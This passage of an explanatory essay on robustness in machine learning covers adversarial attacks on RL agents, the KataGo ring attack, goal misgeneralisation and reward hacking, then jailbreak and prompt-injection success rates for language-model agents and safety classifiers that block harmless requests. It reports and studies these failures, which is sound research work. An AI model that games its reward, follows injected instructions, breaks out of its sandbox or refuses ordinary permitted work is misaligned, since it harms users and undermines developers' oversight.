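With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $d = 0.05$, $p$ is at most 0.0017. In a task of 100 steps, a departure can add at most 100 to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 0.17. Treating 0.0017 as an error rate per step and multiplying it by $T^2$ would give a bound of 17.

Foster and colleagues prove more general results for cloning with the logarithmic loss, including for experts who vary their actions. For those experts, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the task's length after they adjusted the rewards for length.

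The most demanding assumption is that the candidate policies include the expert's. The kart's policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which could hardly reproduce a person's steering exactly. Such a policy will depart from the expert on most laps, however many laps it trains on, and corrections in the states it reaches are then much more valuable. Foster and colleagues also acknowledge that interactive training probably has practical benefits that current theory is too coarse to explain.

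Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the states it reaches itself, without an expert to label them, and it can produce a policy better than any available expert. But the agent learns by trial and error, and mistakes with real borrowers or patients are expensive or harmful, so developers usually train agents in games and simulators.

### Training levels in place of training examples

If a developer trains a policy on $n$ game levels $c_1, \dots, c_n$, training looks for

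$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{total reward in level } c_i\big]$$

Training an agent on a set of levels resembles empirical risk minimisation, with levels in place of labelled examples. The agent can gather unlimited experience within each level, but that experience may contain nothing about other levels.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the effect with CoinRun, a game in which a program generates each level and the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and a gap remained even at 16,000. Many earlier studies had trained and tested agents on the same Atari games, which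 is like reporting training error.

The same group later built Procgen, a set of 16 such games, for *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Beyond a certain point, adding levels also raised agents' scores on the training levels, even though they spent a smaller share of their practice on each one.

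These results are for new levels from the same generator, so they correspond to ordinary test accuracy, not performance under distribution shift. Training on a million of the generator's levels instead of 10,000 adds no information about kinds of level it never produces.

### From simulators to robots and roads

A simulator differs from the real world in ways that its developers may not know about. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) objects to the term "digital twin" because it suggests an exact match, which no model can achieve. Domain randomisation is meant to make the mismatch harmless by varying the simulator's settings, such as friction, weights, lighting and delays, during training. For example, training might cover friction values from half to twice the estimate, a range that probably includes the real value.

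OpenAI tested this in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), with a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another. On the real hand, a policy trained with all the random variations reached a median of 13 positions in a row, compared with zero for one trained without them. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI widened the variations automatically as the policy improved. The hand solved 60 per cent of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20 per cent of the hardest ones. Varied training can also help with some changes that the simulator did not include, since the hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together.

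In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone mostly in simulation, and it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They used recordings from the real drone to correct the simulator, rather than relying on randomisation alone. They note that human pilots can carry on after a crash and cope with changes in lighting, whereas they had not trained the drone to recover from crashes, and its vision system relied on the course looking as it had in training.

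*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, in which copies of the policy drove all the cars. The policy averaged 17.5 simulated years between incidents and did better than earlier systems on three benchmarks, without learning from any human driving. The result is strong evidence about planning in traffic, but it doesn't test whether a policy can recognise a pedestrian with a bicycle or a thin chain across a car park, because the simulator gave the policy the positions of other road users directly.

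Domain randomisation still maximises average reward, taken over simulator settings. If the robot falls in one setting in 1,000, preventing that fall may raise the average less than moving slightly faster in the other 999.

### Small changes to what an agent sees

The attacks on image classifiers need only small changes to work on policies. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method to agents playing four Atari games. An Atari screen has no correct label, so they used the action $a^*$ that the policy itself preferred in state $s$, and looked for a change that made it less likely:

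$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; -\log \pi(a^* \mid s+\delta)$$

Input changes too small for a person to notice made the agents play much worse. This happened with three training algorithms, although agents trained with one of them were more vulnerable. Attacks designed for one policy often worked on another trained separately for the same game. Replacing labels with rewards therefore did not remove the weakness, which is what we would expect if the weakness comes from the network and from maximising an average.

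An attacker can also choose when to attack an agent that acts over time. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action to the others. They did as much damage as an attack on every frame while altering about a quarter of the frames, which suggests that the timing matters.

### Opponents that act strangely

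To alter an agent's observations directly, an attacker needs access to the data passing from the camera to the policy. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can only act in the same environment as the agent. Gleave and colleagues used simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. They kept the runner's policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker, with a reward for stopping that runner.

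The new blocker had less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner but won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary blocker. It fell to the floor and lay in a twisted position instead of blocking the runner, which often stumbled without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games. The blocker had evidently won by producing observations that the runner's policy handled badly.

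These robots were clumsy even against ordinary opponents, so more capable agents might not have had the same weakness. Go provided a better test, because programs trained by self-play are far stronger at it than any person.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win.

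The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not read the network's parameters. The earliest version won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game ends when both players pass, and the rules used for computer Go gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stray stones. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

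The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows how this adversary did against KataGo without the passing rule.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
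|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, so search is not a practical defence. The last two win rates are less certain because they come from only 50 games each.

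The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Training it took a lot of computation, about 14 per cent as much as training KataGo, but exploiting the weakness it found takes little. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

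Other Go programs have the same weakness as KataGo. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either. People using the same strategy have beaten both programs and several others.

### Why self-play did not find the weakness

Self-play looks like adversarial training, since the agent always faces an opponent that is trying to win. Some idealised versions provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but they learn to respond to a wide range of past strategies, while KataGo mostly plays a current copy of itself. That copy does not try to build the ring, because doing so fails against most players.

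Wang and colleagues show that beating stronger players does not always mean beating weaker ones, even at a superhuman level. Their adversary beats KataGo, which beats every person at ordinary Go, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Improving an agent against strong opponents therefore does not guarantee that it will play well against strange ones.

Part of KataGo's training has the same form as supervised learning. The network learns to predict the move that its search prefers and the winner of each self-play game. If a ring of stones decides one game in 10,000, misjudging every ring hardly affects the average loss. The program generates its own labels, but its self-play games contain too few examples of these rings.

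KataGo's developer has suggested a more specific cause, the program's convolutional network. This network passes information between neighbouring points on the board, so it may have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe. Such a rule could work for nearly all groups but fail for one that loops back on itself. To test this explanation, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it by self-play to about the level of the best human players. The transformer had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the only cause. This result makes self-play a more likely cause, though the fault could also lie in deep learning more generally.

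### Three defences and what survived them

Defence should be unusually easy in Go. A player can make only one legal move at a time, and ordinary performance does not trade off against robustness, because a perfect player would also beat every adversary. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including the transformer.

KataGo's developer had provided one of the other defences. From December 2022, he started about one self-play game in 1,250 from a position where a ring was already forming, and he later raised this to a few in 1,000. The resulting networks learned to beat the original adversary. For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary.

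They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' May 2023 result and a figure for heavier search from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
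| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, continuing the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from an early adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from an early adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

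In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. This was a new kind of weakness, and training the adversary took only 6 per cent as much computation as training the program it beat. Nearly all the other successful attacks used some form of a ring of stones. People can defend against all these variations equally easily, but a network trained to handle one kind of ring often failed against another.

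The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo with a little search beat all the adversaries it had trained against in the great majority of games. New attacks also tended to need more computation and work less well against heavy search. The attack that won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move almost always failed at 4,096, although 512 is still enough for superhuman play. Defending against a known attack took little computation, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

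Faster ways of finding weaknesses might therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training an adversary or computing gradients, for varied situations in which an agent does badly. Training against a population of different opponents might also expose an agent to strategies like the ring. Tseng and colleagues suggested this approach but did not test it.

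The attack also assumes millions of training steps against a program that stays the same, Adam Gleave says in Dark Reading's *Adversarial AI Attacks Highlight Fundamental Security Issues*. The owner of an online service could notice and block that much play, or let the program keep learning. But continued learning would give attackers a chance to poison the data, as with fraud models.

### Go results from 2026

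Two reports from 2026 bear on whether the weakness remains, but they do not settle it. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by playing for territory and avoiding complicated fights, so the match is better evidence of the strength of human play than of whether KataGo is still vulnerable to the ring.

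In a livestream described in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026), a Chinese news report, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. His claim closely matches what Wang and colleagues found, but it is a livestream remark, not a controlled test of a current program.

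### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also fail without an opponent. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on the original game, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

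In the training levels, getting the coin and running to the end earn the same reward, so the objective does not favour the intended policy. This is underspecification, with the end of the level working as a shortcut, and more levels of the same kind would not help. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common, but the developer has to notice that the two goals coincide before adding those levels.

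Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. In one, the agent used keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest. Keys were scarce during training. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Describing this behaviour as pursuing a "goal" does not necessarily mean that the network contains a representation of that goal.

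These failures persist even when the agent receives evidence of its mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a partner that knew the order, and learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected penalties. It could observe the penalties, but they no longer changed its policy because its parameters were fixed by then.

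### Errors in the reward

In these examples, the reward correctly described what the developers wanted, but often it does not. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles to hit them. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

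Supervised learning has the same problem when its labels measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

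An error in the reward can do more damage than a similar error in the labels, because the agent's actions affect how often it encounters the error. One wrong label in a million barely changes a classifier's average loss, but if one situation in a million earns far too much reward, training favours any policy that reaches it and stays there. The same applies when the reward comes from a model trained on human judgements, as it often does for language models.

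A more capable agent may find such errors more easily. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with deliberately imperfect rewards. One agent controlled cars joining a simulated motorway, and its reward depended on the average speed of all the traffic. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but a larger one learned to stop its cars on the slip road, blocking the vehicles behind them. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed even though the average journey took longer.

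## Whether reinforcement learning makes language models more robust

Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning (RL), but usually as the last of three training stages. They first pretrain the model on a huge collection of text, using self-supervised learning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Because all three stages shape the released model, it is hard to tell which of them made it robust.

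### Rewards for whole answers

For a prompt $x$ and a sample answer made up of the words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is behaviour cloning with words as the actions. Reinforcement learning instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

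averaged over prompts. Here $r$ is the reward for the whole answer, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Some developers leave the penalty out.

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. For open-ended requests, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices:

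$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If answer $a$ scores 2 points more than $b$, the reward model predicts that 88 per cent of people would prefer $a$. The reward model is itself trained by supervised learning on people's comparisons of answers, so it is least reliable on answers unlike the ones they compared.

With a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty, a step of reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction

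$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, wrong answers contribute nothing to the average policy-gradient update, so the update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Practical algorithms usually compare each answer's reward with the average, which also makes wrong answers less likely. The main difference from supervised fine-tuning is still that the model writes the answers it trains on. As in supervised fine-tuning, the developer chooses the prompts, the objective is an average, and the parameters are usually fixed at release.

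### New rules and new pictures

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. After a first round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained one copy further with the same method and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

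One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four card values into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as stated in the prompt. The other was to follow directions through a city. The model chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly right" in the test. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the pictures, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

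| What changed in the test | Starting model | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, with pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Type of direction, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Type of direction, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

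The card figures are percentages of games solved, and the direction figures are percentages of individual steps the model got right. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent is what you would expect if the model kept answering "northeast" when the prompt no longer allowed it.

Reinforcement learning helped in every test, but often not by much. With new card values, the model still failed at least 85 per cent of games. The improvement in unfamiliar cities was far larger, although the three percentages in that row would fit a test of only 18 routes, with 3, 2 and 14 successes. If so, the model completed just one fewer route after further supervised fine-tuning.

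Reinforcement learning also depended on the supervised stage. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage in the card game, every run failed because the model's rambling replies contained no answer that a program could extract and reward. The model could also revise its answers after a checking program commented on them. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new card values by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten. Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come from practice at using feedback.

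Reinforcement learning could not repair a model that had been through too much supervised fine-tuning. Hangzhan Jin and colleagues (2025) looked at this more closely in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. In their experiments, performance under unfamiliar rules peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined. Reinforcement learning mostly recovered what the model had lost, but only if the supervised stage had been neither too short nor too long. On this account, some of the benefit credited to reinforcement learning comes from repairing damage done by supervised fine-tuning.

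### Better examples for supervised fine-tuning

Several replies argue that the supervised models in such comparisons had poor training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the memorisation to frozen prompts, whose instructions never varied during training. If every prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still get every training answer right. Varying the instructions removes this shortcut. With varied prompts and examples that included the reasoning steps, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

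That result partly changes the question, because another version of the instructions is less novel to a model trained on many versions. But it shows that a supervised model can learn to read the rules. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the conditions of earlier comparisons varied a lot. Chu and colleagues, for example, trained without long worked reasoning. Many other studies tested whether fine-tuning had damaged existing abilities, rather than whether the model had gained one that carried over to new tasks.

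*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that models that handle both images and text generalize better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised examples. It also notes that relatively small models can reason better after supervised training on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

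The amount of data also matters. If reinforcement learning produces 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions and 40 per cent are correct, the model trains on 160,000 answers, 64,000 of them correct. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on one answer per question would be unfair. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of data quantity with Qwen models in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Supervised fine-tuning generalised much better when it had as many correct answers as reinforcement learning, and it generalised as well as reinforcement learning when the total number of generated answers was the same. When the data also came from a careful mixture of sources, it did better than reinforcement learning.

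These results suggest that the examples matter more than whether the training signal is a label or a reward. The two methods can also be very similar in practice. A developer who has a model generate thousands of answers and fine-tunes it on the correct ones is already doing most of what reinforcement learning does.

### Sharpening existing abilities

Reinforcement learning may also raise scores without teaching the model to solve anything new. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and a harder one in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 95 per cent and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 26 to 47.5 per cent. But if the original model gets 256 independent attempts, its chance of solving the harder problem at least once is

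$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99.4\%$$

so it can solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems the original model never solved. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so neither shows what happens in the largest ones.

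Sharpening may still be valuable to users. A bank that uses a model to sort complaints normally runs it once per complaint, so a correct answer that might take 256 attempts to get is of little use. But if reinforcement learning only sharpens, its benefit on novel inputs is limited to tasks that pretraining already made possible.

### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for why reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's earlier abilities. They compared language models and robot models that had learned a new task about equally well by the two methods. The more a model's answers on the new task had moved away from the original model's, the more it had forgotten. They measured this movement by

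$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. The original model gives A 30 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The always-correct policy closest to the original keeps the ratio of A to B, so it gives A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. Its KL divergence from the original is $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model on an expert who always answers B, the divergence rises to $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

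Reinforcement learning tends towards the first result because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just generated. The model generates A more often than B, so it gets more reward from A, and training doesn't push it away from A. Even if it always answered A, its divergence from the original model would be only 1.20. An expert's answers can be anything, including answers the original model almost never generated.

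The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across several versions of both methods. A developer can therefore use data from the new task alone to estimate how much a model has forgotten, which is much easier than retesting everything it could do before.

If this explanation is right, the advantage comes from the source of the answers rather than the reward, so supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers should have the same advantage. The explanation would also fit the earlier results on image networks, where fine-tuning on familiar data distorted features that had been useful on other data. However, a model that stays close to the original also tends to keep the original's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to deliberate attacks.

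### Longer reasoning under attack

Attacks on language models mostly take two forms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model handles for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. The threat model is much broader than for image classifiers, because the attacker can write almost any text and isn't limited to small changes to an existing input.

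Reinforcement learning has taught many recent models to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more of this reasoning makes models harder to attack. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and gave them no adversarial training for the tasks. More reasoning made the models more robust across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero.

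More reasoning helped less reliably against some requests for harmful help. In these cases, the rules did not make clear what the model should refuse, and thinking longer about a vague rule does not settle what it permits. The researchers also found new attacks that target the model's reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang et al., 2025), written in reply, found similar gains in smaller open models, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When it was visible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One reason is that a model that must keep a secret has more chances to reveal it when it reasons for longer. If each reasoning step has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the secret, 100 steps reveal it 9.5 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps 63 per cent of the time. Hiding the reasoning does not completely remove the problem,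 because an attacker may be able to extract the reasoning, or the model may use tools while it reasons.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Models that adversarial training had already made robust gained the most. Less robust models began to benefit when the researchers limited the attack to smaller changes, which kept the inputs closer to the models' training data. Reasoning also improved robustness in models that had received no reinforcement learning, but how much it helps still seems to depend on the training data.

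### Prompt-injection rates

The most detailed recent figures come from the AI company Anthropic, which publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, covers agents that write code, operate a computer's graphical interface and browse the web. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded with reasoning switched on. The brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

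| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 was far more robust than its predecessor on average, but attack success rates varied widely between scenarios. In the computer-use test without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded, all of them in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5 per cent. An attacker who finds such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

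Anthropic describes the threat model as deliberately permissive, because the attacker gets many attempts and can practise on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how an agent is set up, and repeated attempts may expose them. But the automated attacker in the coding test had practised against earlier models, not Opus 5, so one that adapted to Opus 5 might do better.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests, based on the browsing result, that the problem might be over, but also notes OpenAI's admission that it may never be fully solved. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios tested, but even if these were a random sample of real ones, up to about 2.3 per cent of real scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure also assumes that real attackers are no better than those in the test.

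Progress has been fast. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63 per cent with 100. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks on a graphical interface succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time after 200 attempts, and 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

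Anthropic describes the later stages of training only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning. Greater general ability does not explain it, because when the models ran without safeguards, attacks in the browsing test succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time against the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 and only 0.93 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5.

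Reasoning also had no consistent effect. It lowered the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 17.4 to 7.0 per cent in coding but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in browsing. Reasoning made little difference for Opus 5. These comparisons only switch reasoning on or off, so they do not contradict the finding by Zaremba and colleagues that more reasoning often helps, but they show that this is not a general rule for agents.

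### Comparing developers

Comparisons between companies are harder because developers choose different tests. For example, VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported prompt-injection robustness only for connectors (links to outside services) and only against known attacks.

Anthropic also tested several companies' models on the same 1,130 attacks, which the security firm Gray Swan had collected in a public competition with government institutes and other developers. These attacks try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or transferring money. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test does not measure how well each model would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

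OpenAI's models rank differently in its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates for indirect attacks, which are hidden in web pages, emails and similar material.

| Model | Gray Swan attacks, up to 15 attempts | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
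| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Luna was the least robust of the three in one test and the most robust in the other, so a single result is weak evidence of a model's general robustness. Sol also resisted about 99.95 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Those attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained by self-play to find weaknesses. Self-play can miss strategies that a different attacker would find, as it did with KataGo.

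OpenAI says that new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra, its successor to Sol, significantly more robust to jailbreaks. Such claims need to be tested with adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they examined, including many that had seemed almost unbreakable in their designers' own tests.

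### Classifiers around the model

Even a robust model carries out some requests it should refuse. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 refused 89 per cent of malicious requests in Anthropic's coding test. Developers therefore add classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. They can retrain a small classifier for a new threat without retraining the main model, and make it strict on one subject, such as biological weapons, while the model stays helpful on others.

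These classifiers bring supervised learning back into the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used written rules to generate harmful and harmless examples, then trained classifiers on the labelled examples. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and increased computation by about 24 per cent.

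If a model follows one malicious instruction in 100 and a classifier misses one in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past both, provided their errors are independent. Attackers will look for inputs on which both fail, so the real rate may be much higher. In the coding tests, classifiers that inspect incoming material cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by about two-thirds. Against Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11, perhaps by chance.

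A stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests. As with checking payments for fraud, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block anything with at least a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. If the model becomes more capable and a miss becomes 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. Anthropic followed this logic with Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) explains that the model's greater ability in cybersecurity justified a wider safety margin, and that the classifiers would go on blocking some harmless requests as a result.

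Safeguards can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model, with stronger safeguards on Fable that allow its general release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, with reductions of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, and if users were making similar requests, many of the earlier blocks probably stopped harmless work. The classifiers still block most biology research tasks, but a less capable Claude model answers those requests instead.

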